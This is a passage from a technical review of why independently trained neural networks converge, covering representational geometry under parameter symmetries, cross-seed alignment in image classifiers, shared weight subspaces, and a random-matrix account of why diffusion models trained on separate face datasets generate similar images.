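Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. For networks with one hidden layer, they hold the function fixed and calculate how much the hidden geometry can still vary. They consider a broad class of weight changes that leave the output the same for every input. These changes affect the hidden activities only by adding units that have no net effect on the output, duplicating units, or rescaling them.

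Representational similarity analysis can compare two networks using the inner products of hidden activities as the similarities. As a ReLU network gets wider, the range of possible scores against a fixed reference grows until it reaches limits that don't depend on the function the network computes. If the number of test inputs is at most one more than the input dimension, these limits are generally −1 and 1. For P test inputs, adding P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units to the smallest network that computes the function is enough to reach the limits. For 100 inputs, this means adding 4,949 units.

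Umar and Laio used 10,000 test inputs in 200 dimensions, so this extreme case doesn't apply to their comparison. But a wide enough ReLU network can come arbitrarily close to a perfect score with any other ReLU network, even one that computes a different function. It only has to contain strongly amplified copies of the other network's units, arranged so that they have no net effect on its own output.

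These results and Contravariance Theory can both be true of the same pair of networks, although they seem to conflict. Suppose network A computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) with all its weights equal to one, and network B computes the same function but with an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1 for the first unit. Every unit in A matches a unit in B up to scale, so the layers are strongly aligned. For positive inputs, however, a difference in x₁ counts ten times as much in B as an equal difference in x₂, so the nearest neighbors in B depend mainly on x₁. The CCE is sensitive to the relative scale of the units, which strong alignment ignores.

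The two theories also largely agree on what must stay the same. Theiss and colleagues prove that every version of the network has at least one unit for each feature that contributes to the bends in the function. Yamins and Nayebi accept that duplicated or rescaled units can dominate a raw similarity score, and suggest removing their effect before comparing networks.

The dispute is about how redundant trained networks are. Theiss and colleagues argue that models grow along with their tasks, so a harder task doesn't necessarily leave fewer solutions. Yamins and Nayebi argue that many layers are narrow relative to their tasks, and that larger language models keep improving, which suggests that the extra units are useful. But this improvement shows only that some of the extra units are useful, and doesn't show how many are redundant. Yamins and Nayebi propose pruning units or retraining narrower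 networks, which would test redundancy more directly.

Training may also remove the freedom that Theiss and colleagues describe. They show that choosing the smallest sum of squared weights can eliminate irrelevant units and fix the scale of the others, which leaves one geometry for networks of every width. In the example above, this sum is 4 for A and about 102 for B. The theorem doesn't cover an exactly linear function, because the units' bends cancel, but a direct calculation shows that the smallest sum again leaves one geometry, with all units pointing along the teacher or directly away from it, in two equally strong groups. Boursier and Flammarion's networks approach this arrangement when they have enough data. It is less clear that small initial weights lead to the smallest sum on other tasks. Boursier and Flammarion note that, for regression with ReLU networks, the solution that training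 selects is known only for particular kinds of data.

### Independent starts, the same images

Measurements on larger classifiers show how much of this freedom training uses. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) compared pairs of ResNet and VGG networks trained on ImageNet from different random seeds. Unlike Umar and Laio's classifiers, the networks in each pair started independently, but both learned from the same images.

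Kapoor and colleagues matched the hidden activities using any linear map, only rotations and reflections, or only reorderings of the units. By all three measures, agreement was highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth. Rotations and reflections matched the layers almost as well as arbitrary linear maps did. Linear maps should have done much better if training left the scales of features as arbitrary as they are in networks A and B, so feature scales seem to vary little across these networks.

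Individual units matched better than they would if the networks shared only their overall geometry, though far from perfectly. When Kapoor and colleagues only reordered the units of ResNet-18, the correlation between matched activities was 0.72 in the best layer and 0.20 in the worst. After they randomly rotated one network's activities, the best and worst scores fell to 0.58 and 0.15. In vision transformers, a random rotation made no difference. Yamins and Nayebi attribute this to measuring activity in the running total to which each layer adds its result. No unit-by-unit nonlinearity acts there, so their theory predicts no matching units.

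Early layers score high partly because, even without training, they compute almost linear functions of the image, and two such layers are easy to match. Training raised the average rotation score by 145% in the first half of the layers and by 494% in the second half.

Most of the agreement appeared within the first epoch, a single pass through the training images, long before accuracy peaked. Kapoor and colleagues take this as evidence that the input statistics and the architecture cause the agreement, rather than the final solution to the task. The timing is too coarse to prove this, since a network also learns a good deal about the task in its first epoch. But it suggests that separate datasets would produce much of the same agreement, because a network that has seen each image only once has had little chance to fit the details of individual images. Pythia-160m language models with different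 seeds showed a similar pattern: their agreement peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens, then leveled off or fell slightly, while their predictions kept improving up to 300 billion tokens.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested the ImageNet classifiers on 17 sets of altered images. The early layers agreed about as well as before, but the later ones diverged, most on the sets where accuracy was low. This is compatible with the large bias that Yang and colleagues found on unfamiliar images, if networks make similar mistakes even as their hidden layers grow more different.

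### Shared weight subspaces

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, looked for structure shared across models' weights. They stacked the weights of many models with the same architecture, subtracted the mean, and used a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the weights vary most. Across more than 1,200 models, a few directions accounted for most of the variation within each architecture. When they projected five vision transformers from outside the collection onto 16 such directions, average accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 87.8%.

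Kaushik and colleagues conclude that networks converge to shared subspaces regardless of initialization. Most of their models are poor evidence for this because they didn't start independently. The 500 Mistral-7B models are adapters, small sets of weights added to one base model, and the 50 Llama 3 8B models are fine-tuned versions of an existing model. The roughly 500 vision transformers were taken from the public repository Hugging Face without any selection, so many of them may descend from the same pretrained weights. Subtracting the mean removes the common ancestor's weights, but the remaining changes still apply to the ancestor's hidden units in the same order, whereas networks that start independently have no common order.

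The models trained from scratch include nine ResNet-50 classifiers, each trained on a different dataset, and 20 small networks that each generate one three-dimensional shape. Rebuilding the classifiers from a shared subspace gave an average accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 81.0% for the originals. The rebuilt shape generators also preserved the shapes' geometry. However, Kaushik and colleagues give both collections low scores, 0.018 and 0.15, on their measure of how reliably a set of models can reveal a shared subspace. This measure depends partly on the number of models. The result is also weaker evidence if the subspace keeps many directions, since a large enough subspace would preserve any model.

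Their mathematical analysis shows when finitely many models are enough to estimate a shared subspace, but doesn't prove that a small one exists. A shared subspace would be much weaker than the alignment in the linear theory, because two random directions within the same 16-dimensional subspace typically have a cosine of only about 0.25, ignoring sign.

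## Diffusion models trained on separate sets of images

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, are a clear case of large networks converging on fresh data. Two networks trained on separate sets of face photographs can turn the same random noise into nearly the same new face. The networks converge in the function they compute, but the experiments compare only their outputs, not their weights or hidden activities, so they don't show whether the first layers align.

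### From noise to an image

A denoiser is a network that receives an image with added noise and estimates the clean image. To train it, we add independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every pixel of a photograph and reduce the mean squared difference between the network's output and the original. The best possible output is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability given the noisy image.

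Suppose every image is a single pixel, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the noisy pixel is 0.9. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate is 0.60, because the original could easily have been 0. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the best estimate is practically 1.

To generate an image, we start from pure noise, pass it through the denoiser, move a small part of the way toward the denoiser's estimate, and repeat. Some samplers (the procedures that carry out these steps) also add a little fresh noise after each move. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise alone determines which image a given network generates. Subtracting the noisy image from the denoiser's estimate and dividing by σ² gives the network's approximation of the score, the direction in which the probability of the noisy image increases fastest. The distribution of images fully determines the true score.

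Variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks lack this property. They turn a list of random numbers into an image, and rotating those numbers doesn't change their distribution. Two runs can therefore assign different images to the same numbers, much as two linear networks can have different hidden directions r. A diffusion model doesn't have this rotational freedom because its noise has the same pixel coordinates as the images.

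### The same face from separate photographs

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, trained pairs of denoisers on non-overlapping subsets of CelebA. They first removed near-duplicates so that copies of one photograph couldn't make the two subsets alike. Each subset contained 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 photographs, reduced to 80 × 80 pixels. Each denoiser was a 7.6-million-weight UNet, a convolutional network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again.

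With up to 100 photographs, the networks memorized their training images and generated near copies of them, so the same noise led to different faces from each network. With 1,000, the generated faces still resembled a training photograph but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces from the same noise, and these faces did not resemble anything in their training sets. At this size, the error on new photographs also matched the error on the training photographs at every noise level.

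Kadkhodaie and colleagues measured the similarity of two images by the cosine between their lists of pixel values. As the subsets grew, the cosines between the two networks' images rose toward one, while the cosines between generated images and their closest training photographs fell. The second trend rules out the possibility that both networks were copying similar photographs from their own subsets.

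The sampler in these experiments injects noise at every step, and both networks received the same injected noise as well as the same starting noise. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, retested the published networks to separate the effects of the two. The average cosine was 0.91 when the runs shared the injected noise and 0.02 when they didn't. With shared injected noise, using different starting noise lowered it only from 0.93 to 0.89. So for this sampler, "the same noise seed" mainly means the same injected sequence. When Emmerling and colleagues replaced a fifth of that sequence at a time, replacing the first or last fifth affected the final image less than replacing a fifth in between.

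Networks trained on 100 photographs generated different faces under the same conditions, so sharing the injected noise isn't enough to produce the agreement. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also used a deterministic sampler to generate pictures of bedrooms, and networks trained on separate sets of 20,000 images produced nearly identical ones.

Even with 100,000 photographs the convergence isn't perfect. In one example, the two networks started from the same noise, but their paths separated about halfway and they produced different faces. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, reproduced the main result and then tested the networks on photographs with very little added noise. The cosine similarity between the directions in which the two networks moved an image was high at σ = 1 but only about 0.55 at σ = 0.001. At noise levels below 0.05, a network trained on 100,000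 photographs moved images away from the clean original. Kadkhodaie and colleagues stop sampling at σ = 0.05, so this disagreement should hardly affect their generated faces.

### A prediction from the mean and the covariance

Much of the agreement follows from very simple statistics of the images. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) divided photographs from FFHQ, another collection of faces, into two separate sets of 30,000 at 32 × 32 pixels. They trained two networks on each set, a UNet and a diffusion transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. All four networks generated images from the same 512 starting noises with a deterministic sampler.

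Networks trained on the two sets generated images from the same noise that were more similar to each other than to their nearest training photographs. The UNets and the transformers also generated similar images. Networks with different architectures can't start from the same weights, so shared initial weights can't explain this similarity, though they might for Umar and Laio's image classifiers.

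Wang and colleagues compared these images with the predictions of a linear denoiser. For each set they calculated the mean image μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together. For a noisy image x, the best denoiser that is linear apart from a constant is

D(x) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(x − μ)

Along a principal direction with variance λ, it keeps a share λ/(λ + σ²) of the noisy image's deviation from the mean and discards the rest as noise. The complete path from noise to image also has an exact solution. If the starting noise is strong, the generated image is approximately

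μ + Σ^½ z

where z is the starting noise, rescaled to variance one. The model therefore multiplies the noise along each principal direction by √λ.

The linear denoisers for the two sets generated nearly identical images, which also resembled the faces generated by the networks. At 64 × 64 pixels, the linear denoisers' images looked worse, especially around edges. The images from the two sets can nearly match even if the sets don't share individual principal directions, because both formulas use the whole covariance matrix.

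### Finite data act like extra noise

A covariance measured from n images differs from the true one. Wang and colleagues calculated what this does to the linear denoiser when n and the number of pixel values d are both large, assuming that the mean is known exactly. Averaged over all possible datasets, the denoiser has the same form as the ideal one, but with a larger noise level κ in place of σ². They call κ the renormalized noise, and it is the solution of

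κ − σ² = (d/n) · κ · average of λ/(λ + κ)

where λ now stands for a true variance and the average runs over all d principal directions.

Finite data reduce the average share of a deviation that the denoiser keeps, because this share rises more slowly as the variance increases. At σ² = 1, the denoiser should keep half of the deviation along a direction with variance 1. If one dataset understates that variance as 0.2 and another overstates it as 1.8, the shares are 0.17 and 0.64, which average only 0.40.

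If every true variance is 1, σ² = 1, and there are as many images as dimensions, the equation becomes κ − 1 = κ/(κ + 1), or κ² = κ + 1, so κ is about 1.62. On average the denoiser then keeps 1/(1 + 1.62), or 38%, instead of 1/(1 + 1), or 50%.

The effect pulls generated images toward the mean. It is strongest at low noise levels and in directions of low variance, which carry the fine detail. UNets trained on 3,000 faces at 64 × 64 pixels showed the same bias. The faces they generated had smooth textures and resembled an average face, and the variance along middle and weak principal directions was too low. The bias disappeared at about 30,000 images. Because both runs share the bias, comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

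### Where two runs disagree

The denoiser's output for a given noisy image x also varies from one dataset to another. Along a direction v of length one, Wang and colleagues find that its variance is approximately the product of three factors:

- sample size: κ²/(n − m), where m is the sum of (λ/(λ + κ))² over all principal directions;
- direction: vᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²v;
- input: (x − μ)ᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²(x − μ).

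The expected squared difference between two independent runs is twice this variance. With plenty of data, it falls in proportion to 1/n because of the sample-size factor.

If v is a principal direction with variance λ, the direction factor is

λ/(λ + κ)²

which is largest at λ = κ. When λ is much larger than κ, both runs keep nearly everything along that direction, and when λ is much smaller, both discard nearly everything. In between, the decision depends on the measured variance. With unlimited data, when κ equals σ², overestimating a variance by 10% raises the share kept from 0.500 to 0.524 if λ = σ², but only from 0.990 to 0.991 if λ = 100σ².

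The input factor is larger for noisy images that lie far from the mean along directions of high variance. At σ² = 1, the formula's predictions for individual noisy images correlated at 0.94 with the measured disagreement between two linear denoisers trained on 1,000 faces each.

In the example with n = d = 200 and κ = 1.62, each λ/(λ + κ) is 0.382, whose square is 0.146, so m is about 29 and the sample-size factor is 2.62/171, or 0.0153. The direction factor is 0.146. A typical noisy image has a squared distance of 400 from the mean, half from the image and half from the noise, which makes the input factor 58. The variance between runs is the product of these three factors, about 0.13 in every direction. The part of the output that all runs share has a squared size of 0.146 × 2 = 0.29 per direction. The cosine between two runs' outputs, measured from the mean, is therefore 0.29/(0.29 + 0.13)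 = 0.69.

If a few directions had different variances, but too few to change κ, their direction factors would be 0.155 at λ = 1.62, 0.034 at λ = 0.1 and 0.010 at λ = 100.

The peak at λ = κ holds for a single denoising step. A finished image results from many steps, with noise levels from very high to almost zero, so no single κ determines it. The complete path multiplies the starting noise by an estimate of √λ, so the largest absolute differences between two finished images lie along the directions of highest variance. In the linear theory, more data reduces these differences first, and the fine details need much larger datasets before they begin to agree. In the deep networks, more data also reduced disagreement mainly along the highest-variance directions, while disagreement along lower-variance directions stayed the same or even grew.

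### Label noise in one case, sampled covariance in the other

In linear regression with at least as many examples as dimensions, fully trained runs disagree only because of label noise. A denoiser's target is the clean image, which has no label noise, and Wang and colleagues' theory averages over infinitely many noisy versions of every image. Two runs on separate datasets still disagree at any finite sample size, because the denoiser has to learn the covariance of the images, and each dataset gives a different estimate of it.

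We calculated the following values for inputs with equal variance in every direction. The denoiser has σ² = 1, and the last column gives Umar and Laio's run-to-run correlation at SNR = 5.

| Sample ratio α = n/d | κ | Cosine between two denoisers' outputs | ρ* in linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.41 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

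The two cases are similar except near α = 1, where only the regression collapses. There, very small singular values magnify the label noise in the regression. The denoiser multiplies its input by a number between zero and one in every direction, so a small measured variance does no harm. The noise level σ² acts like the penalty in ridge regression, which also removes the collapse. Finished images don't collapse either. With α = 1 and equal variances, we calculate a cosine of 0.72 between the images that two linear models generate from the same noise.

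In regression, W1 keeps its random initial values in directions that the training data never cover. But a denoiser learns to suppress the directions in which its training photographs never vary, because the noise added to them covers every direction of input space.

The deep networks behaved more like the linear denoiser than like unpenalized regression. Their agreement improved as the training sets grew from 300 to 30,000 images, and Wang and colleagues report no dip at an intermediate size.

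### Training sets with different means or variances

If shared means and covariances cause the agreement, changing them in one training set should reduce it. Wang and colleagues tested this by ranking FFHQ faces by their component along the second principal direction. They took sets of 3,000 from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking, and built another set from equal numbers of bottom and top faces. The bottom and top sets have different means along this direction. The combined set has a mean closer to the middle set's but a much larger variance. Two random, non-overlapping sets served as controls.

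Networks trained on the manipulated sets generated less similar images from the same noise than networks trained on the random sets. The images differed especially visibly between the bottom and top sets. The effect appeared in both UNets and diffusion transformers, including UNets trained on sets of 10,000 images.

This result supports the linear account, but it doesn't isolate the mean and covariance. Selecting faces by one component also changes every feature correlated with it, and a network that had learned those features would respond to them too. A sharper test would keep the mean and covariance equal while changing other statistics of the images.

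The evidence from individual images is weaker. The networks trained on the two random sets of 30,000 tended to agree more when a starting noise led to an image close to the linear prediction. But the correlation was only 0.244, so closeness to the linear prediction accounts for about 6% of the variation in agreement. In another test, Wang and colleagues used the theory to predict which of 1,000 starting noises would produce the largest differences between UNets trained on 30,000 faces at 64 × 64 pixels. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured differences was 0.33. This is a good result for a formula that uses only the covariance and the sample size, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

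### What the linear account leaves out

Deep networks trained on separate images differ much more than the linear theory predicts, a gap Wang and colleagues attribute to nonlinear effects. The theory also doesn't account for architecture, although diffusion transformers agreed with each other more than UNets did at every sample size.

An experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues shows how much architecture can matter. They applied one fixed random rearrangement of the pixels to all the faces and trained a denoiser on the result. A linear denoiser, which uses the same directions for every image, would do as well on these images as on the originals, because the rearrangement only reorders the rows and columns of the covariance matrix. The network performed much worse. Their explanation is that such networks denoise ordinary photographs by reducing noise along wave-like patterns that follow each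 image's contours, which the rearrangement destroys. The experiment measured denoising error, so we don't know how much the rearrangement would reduce agreement between runs.

The theory's most important omission is memorization. A linear denoiser can't memorize individual images, so the theory can't predict when memorization begins. A network flexible enough to reach the lowest possible training error would generate only its own training photographs, so two such networks would share only the photographs' general statistics. Diffusion models therefore agree only if training does not reach that minimum, whereas the linear regression solutions agree at the minimum itself.

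Training time matters as well as sample size. Wang and colleagues trained some UNets for 250,000 steps instead of the usual 50,000. The generated images first approached the linear prediction and later drifted away from it. As they drifted, the networks trained on separate sets became less similar to each other.

Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, found that this divergence can begin while the networks are still improving. They trained UNets on separate sets of 1,024 CelebA photographs and compared the images that pairs of networks generated from identical noise. The images were most similar early in training, then became less similar even as the error on new photographs continued to fall for some time. When that error reached its minimum, the generated faces could differ substantially, and some had features of the closest training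 photographs without being copies.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues attribute this to the order in which networks learn. Networks first learn coarse structure, which is much the same in any dataset, and then finer features that depend increasingly on the particular examples. The researchers confirmed this order on synthetic data with a known hierarchical structure, where they could compare the network with the exact solution. In linear regression with one strong input direction, runs also agree best early in training.

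Emmerling and colleagues trained two networks on only 500 butterfly pictures each, and the networks still generated similar images when they used the same injected noise. This result seems to conflict with the need for large datasets, but agreement early in training may also explain it. Training lasted just 50 epochs, so it may have ended before the networks learned much that was specific to their own pictures.

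The linear case predicts how closely the first-layer weights should agree. Suppose a two-layer linear denoiser has enough hidden units, starts from very small weights and trains to convergence at one noise level on images with the mean subtracted. W1ᵀW1 should then equal W2W1, the matrix that the network applies to its input. The first layers of two runs would therefore match as closely as their functions do, up to a rotation of the hidden units. In the example with n = d and σ² = 1, the cosine between the two W1ᵀW1 matrices would be 0.69. None of these studies tested whether the first layers of two UNets agree similarly.
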